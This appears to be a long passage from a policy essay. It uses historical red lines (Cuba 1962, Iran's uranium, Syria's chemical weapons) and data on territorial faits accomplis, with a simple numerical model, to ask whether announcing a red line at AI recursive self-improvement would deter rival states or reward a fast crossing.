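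The shared risk of war can still put pressure on a state after a fait accompli, as long as that state remains exposed to the risk. If Soviet troops had seized West Berlin, Moscow would still have had to worry about nuclear war the next morning. But a state that gained an unanswerable weapon by crossing a red line might no longer have to worry, so the risk would have to deter it before it finished crossing.

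#### The last chance to avoid a clash

Schelling thought it was often better in a confrontation to leave the other side the "last clear chance" to prevent disaster. Lawyers sometimes use this term for the chance that makes one party responsible for an accident. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop forces the other driver to give way. The Greek general Xenophon placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy would know his men could not run. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, did much the same when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, from which he could hardly have evacuated them under fire.

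A clear line can serve the same purpose, because whoever wants to change the status quo has to cross it. Schelling repeated a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When somebody pointed out that it was not worth one to him either, he supposedly replied, "No, but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

The threatened side can try to commit itself irrevocably before it hears the threat, so that only the threatener can still prevent the clash. Schelling noted that it may even make itself unavailable for messages. The worst case is that both sides commit themselves at about the same time, each believing that the other can still stop. An early public announcement makes this less likely, but it doesn't help against a rival that can no longer turn back.

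### Why stopping has to bring safety

In the numerical example, the rival stopped when a step carried a 5 per cent risk, because standing still was safe. If standing still carried a 4 per cent risk of the same disaster, the step would add only one percentage point of risk, an expected loss of 0.5, and the rival would take it. The threat would fail to deter the rival, although crossing would be as dangerous as before.

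Schelling insisted that any coercive threat needs a corresponding assurance. In a discussion of surprise attack, he explained that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner.

Fear can have this effect even when neither side wants to attack. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first.

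A threat that leaves something to chance makes it harder to assure a rival that obeying will keep it safe, because the accident may happen anyway. Schelling compared such a threat to a watchdog that may bite someone who is not trespassing. The danger has to be high enough beyond the line to stop a rival from crossing, and low enough short of it that staying there is clearly better. A government that keeps its forces on permanent alert to make its threat frightening may therefore weaken its own line by also endangering rivals that stay behind it.

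Deterrent assurances get stronger with practice. Every day that one side stays back and the other holds its fire is some evidence that both will continue. It is harder to reassure someone who is being ordered to retreat, since he may give up a mile and then face a demand for another. The American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 had a similar problem. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, in Military Strategy Magazine, says Schelling advised the Pentagon official John McNaughton on that campaign. In his 1966 book, Schelling suggested that Washington may not have known exactly what it wanted the North Vietnamese to do. He thought a government could meet vague demands with less embarrassment, but that it also had to know what would end the bombing.

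If the red line were set at recursion, stopping short of it would be safe for a government only if its rival neither sabotaged research within the permitted limits nor started a recursion of its own. A government that doubted its rival on either point might cross the line even though it would rather not.

Large promises are hard to believe, so Schelling suggested dividing them into smaller ones. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they give the money in many small instalments, each risks only one instalment to test the other, and can stop as soon as the other stops. Rival governments could likewise begin with small restraints that each can check. But instalments protect the givers only because neither can gain much by cheating on a single one. That protection would fail if a state could win everything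 in one step.

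## 1962 to 2025: What rivals did after governments announced red lines

Schelling argued largely from invented examples, such as the child at the water's edge and the driver who threatens to crash. In real cases, rivals have responded to red lines in different ways. Kennedy, Netanyahu and Obama each publicly told a rival what they would not accept. The Soviet Union was already violating Kennedy's line when he announced it. Iran came fairly close to Netanyahu's line but stopped short of it, while Syria crossed Obama's gradually.

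### Cuba: a warning three months late

On 24 May 1962 the Soviet leadership approved Khrushchev's plan to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. It confirmed the decision on 10 June, after Fidel Castro had agreed, and the first ships sailed in July. Kennedy drew his line only on 4 September. A spy plane had just photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on the island, and Republicans were accusing him of inaction two months before congressional elections. In his statement he treated those sites as defensive, but warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive ground-to-ground missiles appeared. On 13 September he told reporters that the United States would do "whatever must be done" if Cuba became an offensive base of significant capacity.

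The first medium-range missiles reached Cuba in the first half of September 1962. The Soviet Union had decided to send them more than three months before Kennedy's first warning, so the warning cannot have caused that decision.

Khrushchev hardly needed an announcement to guess how Washington would react. Castro wanted to publish the agreement as an ordinary defence pact and sent Che Guevara to Moscow in late August to argue for it, but Khrushchev refused. He meant to reveal the missiles in November, after the American elections, when they would be ready to fire. He was attempting a fait accompli against a line he had only inferred, which suggests that a government does not protect itself from surprises just by keeping quiet about what it would resist.

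Kennedy's warnings could still have changed what Khrushchev did next. In early September he could have turned the ships round with little embarrassment, because few people knew what they carried. Instead, on 7 September, he approved sending more short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba for use against an invasion. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in the Soviet archives, treat this as a reaction to Kennedy's first statement. If they are right, the announcement made an operation already under way more dangerous.

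At a 1987 conference of former officials, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, said he believed Kennedy had drawn the line at something he thought the Soviets were not doing and would not do. Sorensen supposed that if the White House had known forty missiles were on their way, it might have announced with great fanfare that it would not tolerate a hundred. He was recalling events from 25 years earlier and guessing at Kennedy's reasoning, but American intelligence did share the assumption he described. As late as 19 September 1962, its formal estimate was that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba.

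Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and the same day regretted having said he would not allow them. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers, according to the White House tapes. He doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much, but he thought that doing nothing after his warning would invite more trouble.

Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, eight days after a spy plane photographed the missile sites. By the 28th, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw, American analysts believed that all the medium-range launchers in Cuba could fire. Khrushchev gave up a largely complete fait accompli in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The missiles in Cuba had not made the Soviet Union safe. The United States was far stronger in the Caribbean, had many more long-range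 nuclear weapons, and could still make every threat it could have made in May, before the missiles arrived.

### Iran: stopping short and speeding up

Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012 that Kennedy's red line in 1962 had prevented war, and that Iran would also back down if it faced a clear one. He then held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line on it, according to the encyclopedia article *Red line (phrase)*.

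The drawing represented the work of enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent, but a country that has reached 20 per cent has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20 per cent uranium for one bomb. He named no weight, but officials and analysts generally took him to mean about 250 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 250 kg at 20 per cent contains around 34 kg of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts 25 kg as enough for a bomb, but some uranium-235 is lost in further enrichment.

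The IAEA's quarterly reports give the figures on either side of the speech:

| Report | 20% gas produced since 2010 | 20% gas in stock |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg |
| November 2012 | 233 kg | 135 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |

Iran kept producing the gas at a steady rate, about 44 kg a quarter, but its stock grew more and more slowly and never reached 200 kg in this period because Iran converted some of the gas into oxide powder. It used the powder to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran and could not feed it directly back into centrifuges.

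Netanyahu's speech may have influenced Iran's decision to stop just short of his red line, but Iran may have wanted to stop for other reasons. It had already sent nearly 100 kg of enriched uranium for conversion into reactor fuel before he spoke. Ehud Barak, his defence minister, said in October 2012 that this had put off the moment of decision by eight to ten months. Iran also needed the fuel, was losing oil revenue to sanctions, and faced the prospect of American as well as Israeli bombing.

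The limit on enriched uranium also left Iran free to add centrifuges. Between August 2012 and November 2013, the number at its two main enrichment plants grew from about 11,500 to about 19,000, including a thousand of a more efficient type. Not all of them were running, but the additions shortened the time Iran would need to turn its stock into bomb material, even while it respected the limit. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued in April 2013 that Iran had in effect crossed the line already.

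Hymans and Gratias contrast Obama's red line, an Iranian nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's, the capability to build one. They trace the disagreement to Netanyahu's assumption that a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is as good as a bomb. When two allies announce different lines, their rival has a choice of focal points. More broadly, Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks early policy towards Iran focused on finding a line because governments like tangible indicators, and neglected the Iranian aims that would determine how much any given stockpile mattered.

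Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent, and by July 2014 it had diluted or converted all of its uranium gas enriched to that level. The fuller agreement of 2015 capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. President Trump left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* interpreted the breaches as an attempt to gain leverage, and warned that they did not justify a red line or the military response that might follow. In April 2021 an explosion, widely attributed to Israel, damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Two days later Iran, which was by then getting little in return for restraint, announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent.

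Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent passed the old 250 kg mark in 2022, and no country bombed Iran in response. American officials had returned to vaguer language. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller quote President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning against advances that came "too close for comfort". In August 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* still urged Washington to identify, declare and enforce a red line.

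By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States joined nine days later. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon, so Iran was attacked without having crossed the line that Obama and Biden had drawn. Inspectors lost track of the uranium after the strikes and still could not confirm its location at the end of 2025.

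### Syria: crossing in small amounts

Obama drew his line a month before Netanyahu's speech. Syria's government had admitted in July 2012 that it had chemical weapons, and on 20 August a reporter asked Obama about them. He replied that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculus. He did not specify what quantity would count or how he would respond.

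Reports of small attacks began that winter. In March 2013 a nerve agent killed about two dozen people in Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. In April the White House told Congress that its intelligence agencies believed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted firmer proof before acting. In June it said it was confident, estimated that 100 to 150 people had died, and promised the rebels more military support.

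Nobody outside the regime knows whether its commanders were deliberately testing Obama. They may just have wanted to drive rebels out of a neighbourhood and found that gas worked. Either way, they learned that Washington would argue for weeks over attacks this small and then impose a mild penalty. RAND (2016) describes how states stretch the accepted thresholds for aggressive behaviour in this way, and this threshold was easy to stretch because Obama had described it in terms of quantity.

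On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. The United States counted 1,429 dead. Other governments confirmed several hundred, but by any count the attack was many times worse than earlier ones and too large to treat as doubtful. Obama prepared to strike. Britain's parliament then voted by 285 to 272 against taking part, and on 31 August Obama announced that he would first ask Congress for approval, which it looked likely to refuse.

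Russia offered an alternative to air strikes. Under an agreement of 14 September, Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and gave up its arsenal. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. A few days of air strikes would almost certainly have destroyed less. In Schelling's terms, Obama's threat failed as deterrence but then had some success as compellence, which is harder, even though he never carried it out.

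However, the red line still did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. From the spring of 2014, Syrian helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine. The treaty lets countries own chlorine for industrial use but forbids using it as a weapon. Syria had also kept some of its nerve agent. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Trump, less than three months into his presidency, fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it came from. A year later, after chlorine killed dozens in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. After the regime fell in December 2024, inspectors said more than a hundred sites might be connected with the old programme.

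### How often states simply take what they want

Three cases prove little about rivals in general. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has tried to count cases instead of relying on individual stories. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways of making a gain, using the example of an armed criminal who wants a rich man's wallet. The criminal can use brute force, by shooting the man and taking the wallet, or coercion, by threatening to shoot unless the man hands it over. He can also use a fait accompli, by grabbing the wallet and betting that the man won't fight to get it back.

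Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) compares every case since 1918 in which a state seized part of another's territory by fait accompli with cases in which a public threat made a state hand territory over. It excludes attempts to conquer whole countries. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports 112 land grabs and 13 successful threats up to 2016, of which 82 land grabs and 2 successful threats came from 1945 onward. Of the 112 land grabs, 28 were attempts by the victim to retake the land immediately, which leaves 84 distinct seizures.

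Most of the land grabs did not start a war. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and only the Falklands seizure led to war. In a century, no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab. His new book, *Taking Territory*, draws on a larger set of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the publisher's summary on Sanctum Books' site. The book's main finding, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), is that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small seizures have persisted.

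These numbers show how states have gained territory, not how often faits accomplis succeed, and they leave out governments that considered seizing land and decided against it. They also concern small gains. Altman regards a fait accompli as viable only when the aim is limited, because it depends on the victim preferring to lose an island rather than fight. Permanently losing to a rival's superintelligence would be a much greater loss.

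In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 had targeted a geographical grey area, meaning either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. He argues that a challenger is more likely to get away with taking such a place, and so is more likely to try. If he is right, rivals mostly look for the unclear parts of a red line, and a clear line gives them fewer opportunities. But unclear borders also give both countries a claim to the land, so some of these seizures would probably have happened even if grey areas offered no tactical advantage.

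Altman also thinks clarity alone is not enough. "A clear declaratory policy is no panacea", he writes in the 2018 slides. He recalls there that Rex Tillerson told the Senate in January 2017 that China must stop building islands in the South China Sea and would lose access to those it had. China kept the islands. Altman thinks tripwires, such as the garrison in West Berlin, are often the best protection, though he warns that deploying one can provoke a rival. *Salami Tactics* (2021) advises American policymakers, much as Schelling did, to leave the decision to escalate with the aggressor.

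### Four kinds of weak line

*Advancing without Attacking* (Altman, 2018) describes how challengers get past a red line. Its main example is the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without firing on anyone, so the Western powers would have had to start a fight to reopen them. They flew supplies in instead. The Soviets could stop the flights only by shooting down aircraft, and they chose not to. Both sides treated the use of force as the real red line, and each looked for a move that would hurt the other without crossing it.

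He says such moves are possible when a line is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, and the recent cases include examples of all four. A limit of 250 kg is arbitrary, because 251 kg is hardly more dangerous. Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" was imprecise. His line was also hard to verify, since investigators needed weeks to establish what had killed people and longer to agree on who had fired it. Netanyahu's line was incomplete because it did not cover centrifuges, and the Syrian disarmament deal had a similar gap because it left the regime with chlorine.

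India and Pakistan fit the theory less well. In 1999 Pakistani troops slipped across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied empty Indian posts near Kargil. India attacked them as soon as it found them. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* classes this as a failure of the strategy of advancing without attacking, and argues that neither country has much respect for a red line drawn at the use of force. Fear of nuclear war seems to have restrained them more. In 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, India answered a similar incursion by invading Pakistani Punjab, but in 1999 it kept the fighting on its own side of the Line of Control. When India raided militant camps across that line in 2016, it again kept the operation too small to risk a nuclear response.

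In 2017 Altman and Nicholas Miller applied the four weaknesses to nuclear programmes. They asked what a government gains and loses by drawing its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. A test is easy to detect, but by then the state already has a bomb. Building a weapon is what governments actually fear, but a state can do much of the work in ordinary-looking workshops, or dispute what counts as a weapon. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion.

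A line at an earlier stage can be easier to police. Reactors that make plutonium are large and hard to hide, so a government that forbids them can usually expect to notice a breach. Centrifuge plants are smaller and emit little that outsiders can detect. The evidence can be thin even with hindsight. Two standard lists of nuclear programmes, by Philipp Bleek and Christopher Way, still differ on whether five countries, including Taiwan and Yugoslavia, ever went beyond exploring the idea of a bomb.

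Altman and Miller also checked Altman's territorial data for salami tactics and found surprisingly few. Only seven disputes since 1918 involved repeated small gains. States that want land have usually taken one piece and stopped. Some faits accomplis involve no probing at all. War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in one step in 1956. Salami tactics may suit chemical attacks and uranium stocks better, because a government can increase them a little at a time.

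### The lines nobody remembers

People who judge red lines by famous crises will underestimate how well they work. When Syria sent troops into Lebanon in 1976, Rabin, by then prime minister, used the phrase "red line" for the point they must not cross. Syrian ground forces largely stayed north of it for years. Few people outside the region remember this, because nothing happened, and it is hard to prove that the Syrians would have gone further without the red line.

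Some commentators made the same mistake during the war in Ukraine. As Defense Priorities observed in 2024, they had watched the West cross one supposed Russian line after another and concluded that it could do almost anything without risking escalation. But Western governments had crossed the lines they judged safe enough to cross, and they refused to send their own troops to fight, partly for fear of what Russia would do. That refusal received far less news coverage than a delivery of tanks.

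Sorensen's recollection suggests that red lines can also look more effective than they are. If leaders draw lines where they expect no one to cross, many lines will appear to succeed even though nobody wanted to cross them. If Khrushchev had never thought of sending missiles to Cuba, historians might now credit Kennedy's September statements with keeping them out.

Invented figures show how different the results of the two errors can be. Suppose governments draw a hundred lines, and in ninety cases the rival has no interest in crossing. In the other ten, the rival is tempted, and the line deters six and fails to deter four. Someone who counts all the lines will report a 96 per cent success rate, while someone who studies only the crossings will see four failures out of four. The line made a difference in six of the ten cases where it could have, but neither observer can find that number,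 because a rival who was tempted and held back looks just like one who never wanted to cross.

Leaders tend to announce red lines when they are already worried about a danger, as Obama was about Syria's chemical weapons, so a crisis that follows may come from that danger and have little to do with the announcement.

None of the three rivals clearly sped up because of a red line. Khrushchev was in a hurry, but he had started in May, before Kennedy announced his line. The Syrian regime moved slowly. Iran had the best reason to rush, because a bomb might have protected it for good and it had been told where the decisive point lay. But American officials later estimated that in 2013 it would have needed two to three months to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and longer to build it. Inspectors were visiting the plants often enough to notice within weeks, and Israeli or American aircraft could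 have arrived soon after. Iran would have needed longer to cross the line than its rivals needed to respond, so both the finish-line argument and the focal-line argument predict that it would stay where it was.

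## Spring and summer 2025: The argument that a recursion line rewards a fast crossing

Between March and August 2025, several critics of MAIM doubted that a recursion would leave a rival as much time to respond as Iran's enemies had in 2013. Most of them asked whether threats of sabotage would work at all, rather than what would happen if a government announced its red line. None of them seems to have stated the finish-line argument in full. Different critics defended its premises, but none has endorsed the argument those premises form together.

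Mazarr comes closest to this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after the first round of the debate. He argues that threats of attack probably won't stop AI progress, especially because a side that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks can then prevent the attack. But he doesn't claim that announcing a line would make this problem worse.

The combined argument is that a state that completes a recursion wins something enormous that its rivals can't take back. The line is only a short distance from completion. Rivals may not notice the crossing in time, or may not dare to respond. A state that tries and fails ends up little worse off than one that obeyed. Announcing the line then lets the state know how far it can safely prepare.

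### The latest possible line

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, tested the proposal against a checklist that he based partly on Mazarr's earlier work. A threat deters a rival only if seven conditions hold:

1. The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can tell when the rival crosses.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes the state is able to carry out the threat.
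5. The rival believes the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

A government addresses the third condition by announcing a line. The announcement may also help with the fifth, since a leader who has made a public threat will find it embarrassing to do nothing. On its own, it does little for the other five.

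MIRI's main worry about a line at recursion is how late it comes. When a rival deploys AI systems that can do research without people, it is already "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Abecassis borrows the term "breakout" from analysts of nuclear programmes, who use it for the dash from permitted work to a bomb. In AI, a state may go from systems that write software by themselves, which the line allows, to a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. If that dash is very short, another state would have to watch more closely and respond faster than he thinks any government could in practice.

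If a government announced an earlier line, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, the line would cover ordinary products, because a company that builds a better programming assistant is also building a better AI researcher. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after its training has finished. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in data centres. Outsiders can see those, but a line there would delay some of the benefits of AI.

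He also expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly. This suits a state planning a sprint, because it can hand more and more of the research to AI while keeping people in whatever jobs the line requires. It then has less left to do when it crosses the line.

Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, makes a related point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that an explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but may also let an opponent come right up to the line safely, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent well away. Mueller was discussing lines that forbid attacks on AI projects, but his reasoning works equally well for a line that forbids a recursion.

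### Seeing the crossing and daring to respond

A state could begin a recursion in a data centre that its rivals have watched for years, without changing anything they can see from outside. Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for much less than American companies were spending on theirs. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold's article criticises a proposal by Hendrycks, who is the magazine's editor-in-chief.

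Arnold expects progress to come in spurts, and one could be over before a rival had confirmed it. Spies would have to watch many companies, some with several sites. The government they were spying on might also spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

A government that can't see clearly what a rival is doing may also attack the wrong target. In one of Arnold's examples, Chinese officials stockpile chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. A state that expects such mistakes can't count on being safe by staying behind the line, so it may attack first, as Arnold fears, or cross the line early.

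Wildeford and Delaney think a government that sees the crossing might still not stop it, for fear of the consequences. They recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that possibility if it sabotaged an American project by hacking it, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to risk nuclear war.

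A state that meant to cross the line could encourage such fears. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres, and keeps its rival uncertain about how far its AI has advanced. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their essay, conceded that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible but destabilising option for a state that wanted to subvert the regime.

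These doubts are weaker if the state that has to respond is far behind. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state losing the race might be quite willing to lose its own AI programme if the leader lost its more valuable one too. A threat to retaliate in kind wouldn't restrain such a state, and a threat to do something much worse might not be believable.

Sabotage that comes in time may still fail to end the project. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other,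 and both carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even air strikes, stopped AI development altogether, though he admits the sample is small.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether governments could keep up repeated sabotage, and it warns that they may be too slow to develop the methods they need. This matters to a state considering a sprint, because a failed attempt is much less discouraging if the state can try again.

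### Having nothing to lose

Whether a threat deters a state also depends on what the state keeps if it obeys. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* on 13 March, soon after the proposal appeared. They argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its AI development suffers essentially the same harm as one that is attacked, namely "loss of the program". If so, the state might as well continue and risk the attack.

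The premise is strong if the threat covers all advanced AI. It is weaker if the threat covers only recursion, because a state can respect that line without halting all its AI work. Its companies can keep selling products and doing AI-assisted research, and they would lose both, at least for a time, if a rival destroyed their data centres.

But staying behind the line is worth much less to a state if its rival crosses. Mueller stresses that a decision to attack is always a choice between attacking and the status quo, and that desperate states have gambled on disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. A government in that position might race to cross the line even if it thought it would probably fail.

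Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to explain why fear of losing control of AI might not hold everybody back. In the model, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. If the system goes wrong, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it.

Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first if no disaster follows, that deploying it costs 10, and that either side's AGI has an even chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 500. The side that deploys first can expect to lose 210, while the side that waits can expect to lose 250. If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the expected losses are 460 and 500. Deploying first is better by 40 however large the disaster is, because each side faces the same risk of it whether it deploys or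 waits.

The problem gets worse if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. Deploying first is then better by 100 if a disaster means a loss of 500, and by 150 if it means a loss of 1,000, so the government that most fears a disaster has the strongest reason to hurry.

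Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other goes ahead. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states decide beforehand whether to race. There, mutual restraint is stable as long as the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Much of the disagreement over announced lines is about which of these situations an announcement would create. The shared danger would hold both sides back if the announcement convinced each that the other would stop, but otherwise it would not affect their decisions.

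The model contains no sabotage and no public red line, but two of the remedies Tan considers resemble parts of a deterrence regime. One penalizes only whoever deploys first, as sabotage does. The other shares the prize so that coming second is bearable. Tan adds that verification can slow the race during development but makes it less stable in the final breakout. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the same idea to nuclear deterrence, claiming that AGI's first-mover advantage turns the balance "from a stalemate into a sprint".

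### A model of the decision to cross

A small model can show how the premises of the finish-line argument fit together. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Let W be the value of completing a recursion, and set it at 100. Staying below the line is worth S, which is 10. If the rival disrupts the attempt, the crossing state loses L. The crossing time is D, and T is the average time that the rival needs to respond. Suppose that once the recursion has begun, the rival is as likely to strike in one week as in the next, as long as it hasn't struck already. The chance of finishing undisturbed is then

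p = exp(−D/T)

which falls by the same proportion with every extra month. Crossing pays if

pW − (1 − p)L > S

With an average response time of two months and a crossing time of six, p, the chance of crossing before rivals respond, is 0.05. The sprint is then worth about 5 on average, less than the 10 the state already has, so the state would not sprint even if it would lose nothing by failing. If the crossing takes two weeks, p is 0.78, and L, the loss from failing, would have to be about 307 to deter the state, three times what it would gain by winning.

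| Crossing time, if the response takes two months on average | Chance of finishing undisturbed | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.2% | None |
| 6 months | 5% | None |
| 3 months | 22% | 16 |
| 1 month | 61% | 129 |
| 2 weeks | 78% | 307 |

The turning point comes when p equals S/W, which is one in ten here. This happens when the crossing takes 2.3 times as long as the average response, or 4.6 months in the table. The prospect of failure is enough to deter a state whose crossing would take longer than that. For a shorter crossing, the rival must also threaten punishment, and the punishment needed quickly becomes very large as the crossing time falls. Equivalently, a state will cross if its chance of failure is below (W − S)/(W + L), which is Powell's measure of resolve in different notation.

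If stopping is as bad as being disrupted, as Rehman and colleagues assume, then S equals −L and the condition for crossing reduces to p(W + L) > 0. Any chance of success above zero then makes crossing worthwhile, however long it takes and however severe the penalty.

Distrust can do some of the same damage. Suppose a state thinks its rival has a one-in-ten chance of completing a recursion first, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. Staying behind the line is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. Deterring the six-month crossing, which previously required no penalty, now requires a penalty of about 6.

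Poor visibility also makes a crossing more likely to succeed. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival never notices the recursion, the chance of finishing a six-month crossing rises from 5 per cent to 14, and the rival needs to threaten a loss of about 5. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. With two free attempts at a six-month crossing, the chance that at least one succeeds is slightly less than 10 per cent, just too low to be worth it. With three, the chance is 14 per cent.

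The formula probably underestimates how often short crossings succeed, because it allows for a rival to strike on the first day. Governments have to check the evidence, hold meetings and get approval. If they always need at least a month, a two-week crossing always succeeds, and no threat to disrupt it can deter anyone.

Governments may also be more cautious than the formula assumes. As MIRI points out, a state may refuse a gamble that favours it on average if the most likely outcome is that it loses a huge investment or starts a war. Abecassis adds that fear or ambition could make leaders take risks they would normally avoid.

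Few published estimates could replace the invented ones. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless. He thinks that if China did expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance it would delay the American project by at least six months. Together, these imply a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. An American president who took the other 58 per cent as the chance of success would cross the line unless the loss from failure exceeded about 114. However, Delaney wasn't estimating how China would respond to a breach of an announced line, and the purpose of announcing one would be to raise the chance of sabotage above 42 per cent.

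### What the announcement itself would change

Most of the critics' premises concern the threat of sabotage, and they would be just as true or false if the line stayed secret. Even without an announcement, a state can infer that its rivals would object to a recursion, as Khrushchev inferred that Washington would object to missiles in Cuba. The announcement itself can start a sprint only if it changes at least one of the model's five quantities in a way that favours sprinting, and it could plausibly change all five. A faster crossing or a more valuable prize would favour sprinting, while a faster response, a larger expected loss or safer permitted work would favour restraint.

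The most obvious danger is that a state could cross the line quickly. If it knows exactly which act will trigger sabotage, it can do everything else first. It can stockpile chips, automate all but a few of the researchers' jobs, rehearse the changeover and then remove the last people on a day of its choosing. However, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a clearly signalled threat would force a state to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if nobody carried the threat out, leaving less for research. A state that prepared thoroughly might therefore take longer to reach the line, even if it could then cross it faster.

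Meanwhile, the government that announced the line can shorten its response time. It can tell its intelligence agencies what to look for, decide in advance who may order an attack, and have the means ready. Allies can share what they see. The government could do all of this in secret, but a public commitment gives slow bureaucracies a reason to move faster. The preparations deter a rival only if it knows about them, because it decides whether to cross based on how quickly it expects a response.

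The announcement may also increase the loss a state expects from crossing the line. Leaders suffer politically when they abandon a public threat, so they are somewhat more likely to carry it out. Mueller considers this a real advantage of explicit lines, but he notes that over the past decade American and Russian leaders have made plenty of threats that they chose not to carry out.

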